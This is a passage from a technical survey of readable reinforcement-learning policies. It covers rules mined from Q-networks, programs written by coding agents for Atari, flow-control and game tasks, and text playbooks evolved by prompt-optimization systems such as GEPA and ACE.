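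2. Find the influential features with LIME, a tool that varies the features around a given state and fits a simple model to the network's responses. Add up each feature's influence over a sample of decisions, separately for taking and for avoiding each action.
3. For positive rules, look for conditions that separate the states where the agent took an action from those where it took another.
4. For negative rules, look for conditions that separate the states where an action had the lowest Q-value from those where the agent took it.
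5. Discard every rule with an accuracy below 0.9 on held-out data, or that applies less than 1% of the time.

In steps 3 and 4, RIPPER, a standard rule learner, adds one condition at a time. Tappler and colleagues changed its scoring to favor conditions that both separate the two groups well and matter to the network's output.

Step 4 marks the action with the lowest Q-value as one to avoid, even if that action isn't bad. If five actions are worth between 99 and 100, it marks the one worth 99, and if two actions are disastrous, it records only the worse one. The agent also rarely takes the actions it rates lowest, so their Q-values tend to be based on the least experience. An accuracy of 90% is also a low standard for a prohibition, because an agent that goes north in a quarter of states already complies with "never go north" in the other 75%.

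The main test was the arcade game PAC-Man, where the agent eats pellets while avoiding ghosts, and can eat the ghosts for a while after swallowing a capsule. One mined rule reads

−action(0) ← f₉ = 0 ∧ f₆₂ = 0.

The minus sign marks a prohibition, and action 0 is going north. Feature 9 is 1 if the way to the nearest pellet leads north, and feature 62 is 0 if there is a wall to the north. In English, the rule is "don't go north if there is a wall and no food there", which could go into a list of plain instructions unchanged. The food condition is probably redundant, because the game accounts for walls when it computes the direction to the nearest pellet, so that direction should never lead into one.

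### Turning a rule round

PAC-Man should avoid walls in every direction, but a network can learn this for one direction and not another. Tappler and colleagues borrow from software testing the idea of a metamorphic relation, which specifies how an output should change when the input changes in a known way. Their relation rotates a rule a quarter turn clockwise, so north becomes east in the action and in every condition about walls, pellets, capsules and ghosts. Repeating the rotation produces four rules from one. They drop conditions on exact coordinates, which makes the new rules broader than the mined one.

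In the largest level, the network had only partly learned some of these rules. One mined rule against going south into a wall applied only when other conditions also held, including that the nearest food lay to the east. In five driving tasks, the relations extend a rule about one nearby vehicle to the others and swap left for right. The swap is less obviously valid, because a road with a merging lane on one side isn't symmetrical.

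During play, several rules may apply at once. LEGIBLE then chooses an action like this:

| Rules that apply | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| "Go north" | Goes north |
| "Go north", "don't go north" | Goes north |
| "Go north", "go east" | Takes the action with the highest Q-value, which may be neither |
| "Go north", "go east", "don't go east" | Takes the action with the highest Q-value other than east |
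| "Don't go north" | Takes the action with the highest Q-value other than north |
| Prohibitions on every action | Picks an action at random |

When the rules recommend only one action, the agent takes it without checking the prohibitions. If a nearby pellet triggers "go north" and a nearby ghost triggers "don't go north", PAC-Man goes north. This priority is strange if the prohibitions are meant for safety.

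### What the rules improved

Tappler and colleagues first enforced each family of related rules separately and counted a significant rise in mean return as evidence of a weakness in the network. For comparison, they enforced random rules that had the same typical lengths and feature values as the mined ones but were not based on symmetry. Across the six PAC-Man levels, 8% to 16% of the mined families exposed a weakness, compared with 0% to 4% of the random ones.

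In three of the five driving tasks, the random rules exposed more than the mined rules did: 14% against 5% on a highway, 20% against 12% on a faster-running version of it, and 24% against 16% when merging. At the 0.05 significance level used, chance alone can produce a rate of up to 5%, so the highway result is little evidence for the mined rules. The driving policies may have been poor enough for many kinds of interference to help, since longer training alone raised the highway return by 65%.

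Finally, the team combined the useful families one at a time, keeping each only if it raised the mean return further. These are some of the results, averaged over five trained networks per task:

| Task | Original policy | Trained twice as long | Guided by rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAC-Man, original level | 1590.5 | 1552.4 | 2013.6 |
| The same without capsules | 784.8 | 796.4 | 1194.8 |
| Highway | 41.7 | 68.9 | 110.4 |
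| Highway, fast version | 48.1 | 74.3 | 193.8 |
| Merging | 23.8 | 25.6 | 28.7 |
| Intersection | 11.5 | 11.7 | 12.7 |
| Roundabout | 361.0 | 499.0 | 777.2 |

On the original PAC-Man level, about four families of rules, or 17 rules in total, raise the score by 27%, and a person could read them in a few minutes. Doubling the training did not help. Keeping the best of many noisy scores somewhat inflates the result, but the gap of 423 points is far larger than the standard errors of 52 and 29. On the fast highway, the averages in the paper's table imply a gain of 303%, or about four times the original return, although its text gives the gain as 274%.

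How well the method works depends on how the network was trained. It was applied here to networks that estimate Q-values, and Tappler and colleagues write that enforcing rules works poorly with PPO, a training method that adjusts action probabilities directly. The mined rules were still useful for diagnosing PPO agents. In PAC-Man, these agents chased ghosts recklessly, and their rules rarely included whether a ghost was currently edible. On the small level, this information appeared in rules at a rate of 0.21, compared with 0.60 for the other agents.

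### Prohibitions that people supply

LEGIBLE extracts its rules from the network, and people supply only the symmetries. In *Rule-based Shielding for Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning* (Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli, 2021), an expert supplied the form of each rule, such as "move fast if the probability that the path is clear is at least x". The logic solver Z3 then found the x that fitted as many of a robot planner's recorded decisions as possible, and a filter called a shield blocked any action that broke the rule. When the team gave the planner a wrong setting that caused occasional mistakes, the shield improved the planner's performance. The shield still worked well when the records used to fit x included some of those mistakes.

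Sometimes people know exactly what to forbid, but the system must learn to recognise when the prohibition applies. *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Han, Dastani and Wang, 2026) uses Sudoku puzzles shown as pictures. A person writes the condition for each move, such as "a 1 may go here only if there is no 1 in the same row or column". The system learns to read the picture from examples labelled only by whether they break the rules of the puzzle. It then sets the probability of each forbidden move to zero and rescales the rest, so probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0, 0.6 and 0.4 if the first move is forbidden. In four domains, the agents learned faster than rival methods and broke far fewer constraints. As with NUDGE's rules about enemies, though, a readable rule can still fail to block a forbidden move if the network misreads the picture.

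### Coverage and conflict in practice

When a rule applies only 1% of the time, the network still selects the action the other 99%. Adding more rules increases coverage but also creates conflicts. Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, measured coverage and conflicts in rules derived from written explanations of trained networks. Dividing each feature into seven levels instead of two reduced the average number of conditions listed under more than one action from 2.9 to 0.3, but raised the share of states that no rule covered from 2.1% to 6.7%.

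When they included all situations, rare as well as common, the rules covered every state, but the F1 score for matching the network's actions fell from 54% to 43%. For the mountain car, one of their best rule sets had about 16 conditions and agreed with the network in 93% of states. It took about 126 steps on average, slightly more than the one-line velocity rule.

Conflicts matter even more when the rules come from several networks. Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, trained eight networks on each of two tasks and divided every feature into four ranges. If a network took the same action at least eight times and at least 70% of the time in a combination of ranges, that combination and action became a rule. An earlier version required 90%, which left so few rules that none applied in the test, and a fallback network made every decision.

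On cart-pole, the combined rules covered 98.3% of steps and conflicted in only 0.4%. Yet they scored 206, while four of the eight networks reached the maximum of 500. On acrobot, the rules covered 95.7% of steps but conflicted in 89.2%. Following the most consistent matching rule gave a return of −443, worse than the −187 from picking a matching rule at random.

Liu traced this odd result to the data. The rules were drawn from behaviour during training, when the networks still chose actions partly at random, but the test used each network's single preferred action. When the rules were based on preferred actions instead, choosing the most consistent rule scored −142 and choosing one at random scored −234. A list of rules therefore doesn't fully describe a policy unless it also specifies how conflicts are settled and which behaviour the rules were drawn from.

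### A guided policy is a different policy

A mined rule describes the network it came from. A generalised rule can raise the return only by changing what the agent does, so wherever it helps, it does not accurately describe that network. For example, "Don't go south into a wall" correctly describes the guided PAC-Man agent, but a reader who took it as a description of the network would miss that the network, without the rule, sometimes does go south into walls.

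Another of Liu's experiments shows that the two also need separate scores. During training on cart-pole, a program repeatedly derived rules from the agent's record and forced the agent to follow them. On average, 68% of the evidence behind the final rules came from actions the rules had forced, and the program never withdrew a rule. Networks trained without this interference averaged 327. Networks trained with it averaged 272 with their rules switched on and 225 with them switched off.

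The averages don't show how much the rules helped some networks and hurt others. One network's score fell from 486 to 96 when it was combined with its rules, while another's rose from 218 to 500. Someone who checks only the rules or only the network could therefore approve a combination that fails.

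## Can a language model write the policy as a readable program?

A program can express more than a decision tree or a rule list, but good programs used to be hard to find. Coding agents, which are language models that write, run and revise code in a loop, have made this much easier. In several studies from 2026, programs written by coding agents match or beat neural networks trained on the same tasks. Most of these studies claim that the programs are readable but don't test whether they are.

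### Searching a small language

Before language models, researchers usually designed a small policy language and had a computer search for a good program written in it. *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (Gumin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work and uses such a language for 14 games in which a character moves around a continuous space. The language has conditions, distances, directions and a few actions such as "go to this object".

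Even a tiny language allows too many programs. With one variable x and one operation f that takes two inputs, the number of expressions up to depth d is

N(d) = 1 + N(d − 1)².

Starting from N(1) = 1, this gives 2, 5, 26, 677 and 458,330 programs for depths 2 to 6, and about 210 billion at depth 7. Most of these programs are also useless. If every program in a random sample earns no reward, a search that keeps the best ones has no basis for choosing among them. Genetic programming, which breeds programs by mutation and recombination, has this problem. It also tends to produce bloat, which is useless code like the unreachable lines in the evolved mountain-car list.

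In 2018 Abhinav Verma and colleagues introduced PIRL (programmatically interpretable reinforcement learning), which trains a network and then uses it to guide the search for a program that imitates it. Imitation gives the search a way to rank programs that fail. If two driving programs both crash at the first corner, the one that agrees with the network more often is the better starting point. According to Gumin and colleagues, the resulting programs for a racing simulator switch between several PID controllers, formulas that correct an error according to its size, its running total and its rate of change. In 2020 Jeevana Priya Inala and colleagues used a similar approach to produce a program that parks a car by switching between a handful of modes. Like distilled trees, both methods are limited by how well the small programming language can express what the teacher does.

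The other remedy is to shrink the space of possible programs. Gumin and colleagues ban dozens of redundant patterns, such as "if not B, do A, otherwise do C", which is the same as "if B, do C, otherwise do A". Each ban also removes every larger program that contains the pattern. In the toy language above, forbidding f inside the second input of another f leaves only one new expression at each depth, or 7 in total at depth 7. Some bans also exclude programs that are not redundant, on the assumption that they are rarely useful. The search then tries the remaining programs, shortest first, and tests about 2 million policies per game in 20 minutes on a laptop.

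### The present loop

A language model starts with a fair idea of what a sensible program looks like, but its first attempt is often poor. Weng (2026), in *Learning Beyond Gradients*, asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.4, to write a strategy for the Atari game Breakout, and the result was mediocre. A low score could have come from misread controls, a faulty ball detector or a bad strategy, and the score alone could not separate these. Weng therefore had the agent maintain a whole cycle of experiments:

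1. Try out the actions and inspect the observations to learn what they mean.
2. Write code that detects the relevant objects.
3. Write a policy and play full episodes with it.
4. Log the score and settings of every trial, and save videos.
5. Find the cause of a failure in the logs or replays, and edit the code.
6. Simplify the code and rerun earlier cases to check that they still work.

The last step is regression testing, a standard practice in software engineering. It matters because a rule that fixes one situation can easily break another. Weng calls the whole process heuristic learning. It changes no network weights, and the agent can use any feedback it can read, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning mostly uses the reward.

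### Breakout from 387 to 864

In Breakout the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Clearing two walls gives the maximum score of 864. Codex found the colours of the ball, paddle and bricks on the screen, then searched the game's 128 bytes of memory for values that followed their positions. The OCAtari team had done this kind of work by hand. A first version of the policy scored 99, and these versions followed:

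| Score | Problem in the previous version | Rule added | Settings in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 387 | | Move the paddle to where the ball will land, allowing for bounces off the side walls. | 3 |
| 507 | The ball fell into a repeating path that hit no new bricks. | After 1,024 steps without a point, aim up to 12 pixels to one side of the landing spot, and keep changing the offset. | 6 |
| 839 | The paddle ran too far ahead of fast, low balls. | For such balls, aim three steps ahead instead of six. | 8 |
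| 864 | Late in the game, the sideways offset pulled the paddle away from the ball. | After the first wall, shrink the offset to zero as the ball gets near, and correct for the paddle's one-step delay. | 13 |

The rise in score from 387 to 507 shows why replays help. Codex worked out from the video and the last few dozen steps of the log that the ball was repeating a loop and had to be knocked off that path. Someone who saw only the score might have kept improving the policy's accuracy, even though it already returned the ball reliably.

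The published commands for the first three versions run one episode each, while the final version scored 864 in all three of its test episodes. Codex later replaced the memory readings with detectors that use only the picture, and this version reached 864 after 14,504 steps of play. Weng points out that the agent reused the finished controller and changed only how it found the ball and paddle, so this was not learning from scratch.

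Weng then ran the same procedure, without human hints, on 57 Atari games. With the better of two input types for each game, the median score was 0.83, where 1 is the human baseline. Neural policies trained with two standard implementations of PPO reached 0.80 and 0.98. The programs did much better than PPO early on and about as well after ten million steps. This comparison is based on steps in the game and leaves out the computation needed to run the language model.

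### Programs that plan and programs that replay

Some of Weng's other controllers are readable as code but don't consist of situation-action rules. For Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, Codex first wrote a rhythmic gait in which each joint follows a wave. After some tuning, the gait earned an average return of 3,162. Codex then added online planning. At every step, the program uses its own copy of the simulator to simulate dozens of small variations of the gait a few steps ahead, then carries out the first action of the best one. This version averaged about 6,005, within the usual range for neural policies. Weng's controller for the running robot HalfCheetah, which averaged 11,837, also plans this way.

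Planning therefore accounts for much of the Ant result. The usual neural policy has no simulator to use while it acts, so the comparison favors the program. The planner also isn't simulatable, because a person can read how the program chooses an action but can't work out by hand which action it will choose.

*When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?* (Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill, 2026) describes PromptPO, which uses Google's Gemini 3 Pro to write policies as programs. The model receives Python descriptions of the states, actions and reward, but not of how actions change the environment. In each round it writes ten candidate policies, gets a report on the best one and tries again. On randomly generated grid worlds, it wrote planners without being asked to. These programs estimated the effects of moves from earlier play, then ran a textbook planning algorithm at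 every step. Across 19 environments, PromptPO matched or beat the best standard method in 15, and in 11 it needed less than a tenth as much interaction with the environment. It fell short on simulated robots controlled by setting a torque for each joint, but did well on robot arms controlled by moving the gripper.

At the other extreme, one of Weng's runs produced a program that makes no decisions. It scored 400 points in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with long routes and rare rewards, by playing a fixed list of 86 moves from a particular starting seed without reacting to the screen. Every line is easy to read, but the list has no rule for what to do if the character ends up somewhere else. Weng treats this as a sign that such games need another kind of program, with search and ways to recover from mistakes.

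### Thirteen flow-control tasks

The best-controlled comparison with neural policies is *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents* (Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem, 2026), which used 13 simulated fluid-dynamics tasks, such as reducing the drag on a cylinder with small jets. The coding agent, mainly GPT-5.5 in Codex, had the same number of simulation steps as the neural training runs, and steps in trials it stopped early counted toward that total. It could not read hidden variables, load trained networks or copy the simulator to look ahead, which rules out the kind of planning Weng's Ant relies on.

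The programs scored higher than the best neural policy on eight tasks, about the same on two and lower on three. In a turbulent channel, the program cut drag by nearly 40%, compared with about 30% for the best network. On the cylinder task, the program scored slightly lower than the best network. But when the researchers extended the test from 80 steps to 400, the PPO network became unstable soon after step 80, while the program and another network stayed stable.

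Garnier and colleagues print 12 of the controllers, each in 6 to 16 lines of pseudocode. One of the longer ones stabilises a thin film of liquid running down a surface. Each of its five jets has sensors just upstream that measure the flow rate, which is 1 when the film is undisturbed. From these readings, the program calculates

signal = mean − 0.58 × slope + 0.92 × curvature − 0.23 × last.

Here "mean" and "last" are the average reading and the last reading, each minus 1. The slope is the last reading minus the first, and the curvature is the middle reading minus the average of the first and last. The command to the jet is then

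command = −0.35 × (signal from 11 steps ago) + 0.03,

with the first term 5% weaker at each successive jet. The program sets commands smaller than 0.05 to zero, and smooths the rest by mixing 16% of the new command with 84% of the previous output.

The controller responds to the crest of a wave but does not respond to a film that is evenly too thick. If the flow rate is 1.1 everywhere along the sensors, the signal is 0.08 and the command is close to zero, so the jet stays off. If the readings rise from 1.0 to 1.2 and fall back to 1.0, the average is the same, but the signal is 0.28 and the command is about −0.07. The 11-step delay gives the crest time to travel from the sensors to the jet.

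Readable code also made it easier to see what the agent changed when it adapted the controller to ten jets. The agent cut the delay from 11 steps to 8 and the factor from 0.35 to 0.28, raised the smoothing from 84% to 90%, and made each successive jet 3% stronger instead of 5% weaker. After about 500 episodes, the adapted controller beat the best neural policy.

The line counts can be misleading, though. One six-line controller multiplies the entire observation by a learned list of weights, which appears in the listing by name only, without its values. It is in effect a linear policy, and as hard to read as its weights. Two others do not respond to the flow. One follows a fixed schedule defined by 18 numbers, and the other alternates between two wall movements every 42 steps to mix a fluid.

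The results depended heavily on the language model. On seven of the tasks, the average normalised score was 1.13 for GPT-5.5, 0.98 for Claude Fable 5, 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.50 for Gemini 3 Pro. With GPT-5.5, each task cost about $12 in model fees.

### Against human programmers

Neural baselines may be badly tuned, so archived human-written programs are a useful second baseline. In *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark AAArena from an annual programming contest at Tsinghua University. It has 12 games and 1,920 programs written by contestants. For each game, a coding agent gets the rules, one reference program, up to 128 test matches with detailed replays, and up to 16 evaluations against all the archived programs. The final ranking uses the agent's best evaluated version.

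In October 2026 the best configuration, Claude Opus 5.5 running in Claude Code, came first in six of the 12 games, meaning that its program was rated higher than any archived program. GPT-6 Sol and GLM-5.3 each came first in four of those six games, and no configuration came first in the other six. The agent improves its program against the same opponents that decide its rank, so the result may not carry over to new opponents.

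Results were weaker in games with longer rules. To measure length, Yang and colleagues rewrote each rulebook in a common formal notation and counted its elements. Chess has 1,551 by this count, and the 12 games range from 1,127 to 6,368. Agents came first in five of the six games with the shortest rules, but in only one of the six with the longest. But the games with longer rules also had more opponents, with at least 170 archived programs each, compared with at most 141 in the others. The best of 300 human-written programs will tend to be stronger than the best of 50, so the number of opponents may explain part of the pattern.

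GLM-5.3's work on Dorado, a game about mining gold and upgrading heroes, illustrates the loop. The program started at rank 41. It reached rank 14 after the agent made it stop sending several miners to one mine, where their yields don't add together, and keep track of when each mine is open. Concentrating upgrades on two heroes took it to rank 3. A final rule that let a single hero counterattack only after sustained aggression brought it to rank 2. Along the way, a version with four heroes fell to rank 46, and one that used a sacrifice ability unconditionally fell to rank 43. After such failures, the agent went back to its best version. In four games where GLM-5.3 had done poorly, tripling its practice budget improved the best program in two and left the other two unchanged.

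### When exhaustive search does better

Coding agents don't always beat the older approach. In September 2026 Gumin and colleagues gave a GPT-5.5 coding agent and their exhaustive search 20 minutes each per game on their 14 games. The coding agent averaged 0.76 on a scale where the search scores 1.00. It tested only about 540 policies per game, compared with 2 million for the search, and often settled on an idea too early. In one game, a mouse can press a button to make cheese appear. The search found that the best strategy is to press the button many times and collect all the cheese at the end, but the coding agent missed this.

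A combination of the two averaged 1.23. The agent writes the outline of a program with one part missing, and the search tries every short expression that could fill the gap. For a maze game, this produced a policy that fits in a few lines. The character heads for the goal if the way ahead is clear or the goal is close enough to reach given the obstacles. Otherwise it takes the direction with the highest product of three scores: free space, pointing towards the goal, and pointing somewhat to the right of it. The character escapes from narrow dead ends this way, though it may get stuck in wide ones.

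The policy language contains only one number, 2.5, so the coding agent could not tune thresholds and delays as it did in Breakout and in the falling film. The result shows that exhaustive search works well in a small language, and it doesn't contradict the agents' success in Python. A PPO network still scored higher on average than any of the program methods, mainly because of two games. In one of them, programs in this language could not press a button as quickly as the network did.

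### Partners, opponents and pictures

Code written from instructions can also follow conventions that people already use. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25, players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. Experienced players agree on what the hints mean. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a written description of one such set of conventions and had them write a policy within two hours. The researchers then paired the policy with the Will-Hanabi bot, a community-built program that follows the same conventions.

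| Policy | Playing with a copy of itself | Playing with the Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|
| Neural baselines | 24.1 to 24.5 | 4.0 to 5.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, no conventions given | 20.6 | 14.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, conventions given | 21.8 | 20.3 |
| Network trained to follow GPT-6 Astra's code | 24.3 | 22.0 |

The neural baselines play almost perfectly with themselves but were not given the bot's conventions, which accounts for much of their deficit. The code policies are weaker in self-play, probably because it is hard to hand-code how each hint in a long game should change a player's beliefs. The method in the last row combines the two strengths, but its policy is a network again. Earlier work with models such as GPT-5.2 found that policies written by language models coordinate badly even in simple tasks. Chirra and colleagues used newer models and also let them revise their code, so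 both changes may have helped.

In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) use a language model to write policies for competitive games. The model repeatedly writes a program that beats a mixture of its earlier programs. They score a policy by its average winnings minus an estimate of how badly an opponent could exploit it. In repeated rock-paper-scissors against 43 programs from past competitions, one version scored 122.1, while the same scheme with neural networks scored −532.1. The researchers call the programs interpretable, but some combine many predictors of the opponent's next move, so they may be hard to follow in the same way as an ensemble of weighted rules.

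A much weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, was enough for two standard control tasks in *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The method, MLES, gives the model pictures of what a policy did as well as its score, and the model proposes changes. With 2,000 requests per task, the programs performed about as well as PPO at landing a spacecraft and driving a racing car. Each program comes with a short written explanation of the idea behind it.

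### Do the programs stay readable?

A program that grows by patches can become hard to read. Weng describes how this used to happen with hand-written rules: one rule fixed case A, case B broke the next day, somebody added another "if", and eventually nobody dared to delete anything. Weng argues that coding agents make such systems practical to maintain, and measures their difficulty by the number of rules, states, tests and past constraints that whoever edits the program must consider at once. By this standard, a well-organised program of 500 lines can be easier to work with than 80 lines that all affect each other.

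Weng expects stronger models to handle more of this complexity. But people may not be able to follow a program that an agent can maintain, and this may happen more often as models improve. The Hanabi study hints at this problem, since Chirra and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to help interpret the policies that the coding agents had written.

None of these studies reports how program size changed over a run, but the number of settings used in the Breakout commands is a rough substitute. It rises from 3 to 6, 8 and 13 over the four versions, not counting constants left at their default values. The rules also begin to interact. The fourth version changes how the second version's sideways aim works, so to predict the paddle's movement late in the game, a reader has to combine the two and know how long ago the last point was scored. Two of the 13 settings may be leftovers. They belong to an adjustment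 for unevenly cleared bricks, which Weng lists among the things Codex tried but not among the changes that raised the score.

Across the 14 games of Gumin and colleagues, the longest program the coding agent tried had 69 elements on average, compared with 21 for exhaustive search, yet the coding agent scored lower. In AAArena, simple rules and hand-weighted scores make up 79% of the decision code in the average final program, so most of the code takes a familiar form. But the code can be long. Line numbers in the excerpts from the Dorado program go up to 477, which is far more than a page.

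To control this growth, Weng recommends periodically merging several patches into one simpler rule while continuing to absorb new feedback. In the Atari runs, the agent had to simplify its code after every new best score and keep the simpler version only if the score held up. Weng doesn't report how much shorter the programs became. Garnier and colleagues had their agent remove parts of a controller one at a time and test what was left. For the turbulent channel, every part turned out to matter. These simplifications are checked only against the score, so a confusing line that earns a few points will stay.

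Readable code has already helped researchers catch memorised answers in policies. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill used a language model to help search PromptPO's policies for copied information, and found a maze layout from public documentation in one of them. They then switched to a maze of their own. Early versions of one of Weng's programs for a shooting game had separate branches for particular random seeds, but the final version does not. In a neural network, memorised answers like these would be spread over the weights and much harder to find.

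Researchers have mostly not yet tested whether people can do more with these programs, such as predict an action or spot a bad rule. Limiting the length of the programs would also be easy. Weng's instructions for the Atari runs set a limit of 20 million game frames but no limit on length, asking only that the policy be "simplified where possible".

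## Can the rules be plain sentences that a language model follows?

A language model can also choose the actions itself, with the rules given to it as plain sentences. At every step it reads the history of the task, the latest observation and a text of rules, such as "when the search returns nothing, don't repeat it; change one word". It then writes the next action:

action = M(rules, history, observation).

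M is the language model. Its weights stay fixed, and learning changes only the text. The agents in this section mostly answer questions, shop on simulated websites, do chores in text-based households, or operate apps through code. The return usually depends only on whether they complete the task.

### The learning loop

Most of these systems edit the text in a similar loop:

1. The agent attempts some training tasks with the current rules.
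2. A language model reads the records and compares successes with failures.
3. It proposes new rules or changes to old ones.
4. The model, or ordinary code, merges duplicates and deletes bad rules.
5. The agent tries the new text on held-out tasks, and the system keeps it only if the score improves.

Several well-known systems skip the fifth step. An early one is the agent in *ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023). It retries each training task a few times, which often yields both a failed and a successful attempt. GPT-4 compares the two and can add a rule, edit one, or vote one up or down. A new rule starts with 2 points, gains one for each edit or upvote, loses one for each downvote, and is deleted at zero.

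On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, the rules raised the success rate from 28% to 36%. Adding records of similar solved tasks raised it to 39%. When the researchers replaced the learned rules with ones they wrote by hand, the success rate was 32%. In the household tasks, one learned rule was to consider an item's typical use when searching for it. The agent had previously started its search for a pan in drawers and cabinets, but with this rule it looked on the stove first.

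ExpeL shows the model every rule at every step. *AutoGuide* (Fu, Kim and colleagues, 2024) instead attaches each rule to a situation. Its program compares a better and a worse attempt at the same task and finds the first step where the actions differ. A language model then describes the situation at that step and writes a guideline for it. For example, one guideline for Reddit's main page is to reach a specific forum through the "Forums" link just above "Wiki". At each step of a new task, the model describes its current situation, and the program shows it only the guidelines filed under that description.

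These are situation-action rules in the strict sense, except that a language model decides whether the condition holds. On a replica of Reddit, the agent completed 47.1% of tasks this way, compared with 21.8% when it saw all of ExpeL's rules at once and 8.0% without rules.

### GEPA: evolving the whole text

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) keeps a pool of complete prompts and improves them by trial and error. The program picks a prompt, runs it on a few training tasks, and gives the records of those runs, the scores and any error messages to a language model, which rewrites the prompt. If the new version does better on the same tasks, the program scores it on a validation set and adds it to the pool. At the end, the program returns the prompt with the best average validation score.

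Always rewriting the best prompt so far tends to get stuck, so GEPA chooses among the prompts that are best on at least one validation task. Suppose three prompts have these scores:

| Prompt | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average | Chance of being picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.53 | 2/3 |
| B | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.63 | 1/3 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0 |

Prompt C has the best average but leads on no task, while prompt A has the worst average but leads on two. The reason to select A is that it may contain a lesson the others lack. On four benchmarks, selecting prompts this way raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always picking the prompt with the best average.

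One HotpotQA prompt began as a single line asking for a search query and ended up about a page long. The final version includes the advice that if the first search found the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the next search should name the region.

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that changes the model's weights. Both started from Qwen3 8B, a small open model:

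| Benchmark | Before learning | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| HoVer (checking claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| PUPA (protecting private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

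GRPO used 24,000 attempts per benchmark, while GEPA used about 3,900 on average, most of them for validation. GRPO gained only one point on HotpotQA, so a better-tuned run might close much of the gap with GEPA. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) found that reinforcement learning tended to reach a higher reward than GEPA in three environments, but needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many model calls. Prompt optimization therefore improves faster from few attempts, but it doesn't reliably produce a better final result.

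### Short or complete

A short text is easy to read, but it may leave out the details that made the agent succeed. *Agentic Context Engineering* (ACE; Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme case, which it calls context collapse. It occurred in an older system, Dynamic Cheatsheet, in which a language model rewrites all its notes as it works. The test was AppWorld, where an agent operates simulated apps by writing code. By step 60 the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens (pieces of words), and accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the model achieved without notes.

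ACE avoids this by never rewriting the whole text. Its "playbook" is a list of separate entries, each with counters for how often the model labeled it helpful or harmful. One model plays three roles: the Generator attempts a task, the Reflector extracts lessons from the record of that attempt, and the Curator turns the lessons into new entries. Ordinary code then inserts the entries and merges near-duplicates.

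On AppWorld, ACE raised the average score from 42.4 to 59.4, while GEPA reached 46.4. On two financial benchmarks, ACE raised the average from 69.1 to 81.9, while GEPA reached 72.5. When Zhang and colleagues let ACE rewrite the whole playbook at each update, its gain on the standard AppWorld test shrank from 17.0 points to 3.6. Feedback also matters, since an agent that learned during the test without seeing the right answers dropped from 70.7 to 67.3 on one of the financial benchmarks.

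The opposite danger is a text that only grows. *DeepEdu-F* (2026) followed a version of ACE that could add entries but not revise or delete them. After 1,000 training steps, the playbook had 919 entries and about 147,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. Accuracy peaked at 57% after 150 steps and ended at 7%, largely because the agent stopped giving answers in the required form.

GEPA's prompts can also grow long, although Agrawal and colleagues present brevity as one of their strengths. In *Reinforced Agent* (2026), GEPA lengthened a prompt from 358 to 1,599 tokens, with gains of 1.5 and 2.8 points. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), a prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 and then 195. The additions were mostly lessons about individual training tasks, and they transferred poorly to new ones.

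Other successors try to control what enters the text. *GEPA-Curator* (2026) filters out training tasks whose results are too noisy to learn from, and reports gains of up to 21.2% over GEPA and ACE. *RIZZ* (2026) keeps separate playbooks for different families of tasks, because a rule that helps one family may harm another.

### Finding the harmful rules

Deleting bad entries requires identifying them, which the agent does poorly. In *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) reran ACE and Dynamic Cheatsheet with three models on three benchmarks. In one AppWorld setting, they built three ACE playbooks from the same tasks in different orders. The agent scored 82.5, 58.9 and 30.0 with the three playbooks, and 78.4 without one.

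One of the harmful rules in a related AppWorld run required the agent to always give a concrete, non-empty answer when finishing a task, but many AppWorld tasks should be finished without one. The model had marked the rule as helpful 123 times and never as harmful. The rule applies at the end of every task, so the model credited it whenever the agent succeeded.

Pham and colleagues replaced this judgement with an experiment. They sort the entries into eight blocks by topic, and for every practice task they include or leave out each block by the toss of a coin. The effect of a block is then

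effect = (average success with the block) − (average success without it).

With n practice attempts, the standard error is about 2σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of results on the same task. If every attempt either succeeds or fails, σ is at most 0.5, so the standard error with 400 attempts could be as large as 5 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a block that does serious damage, but measuring a single rule's effect to within half a point could take 40,000 attempts. Most individual sentences in a playbook therefore have effects too small to test by success rate alone.

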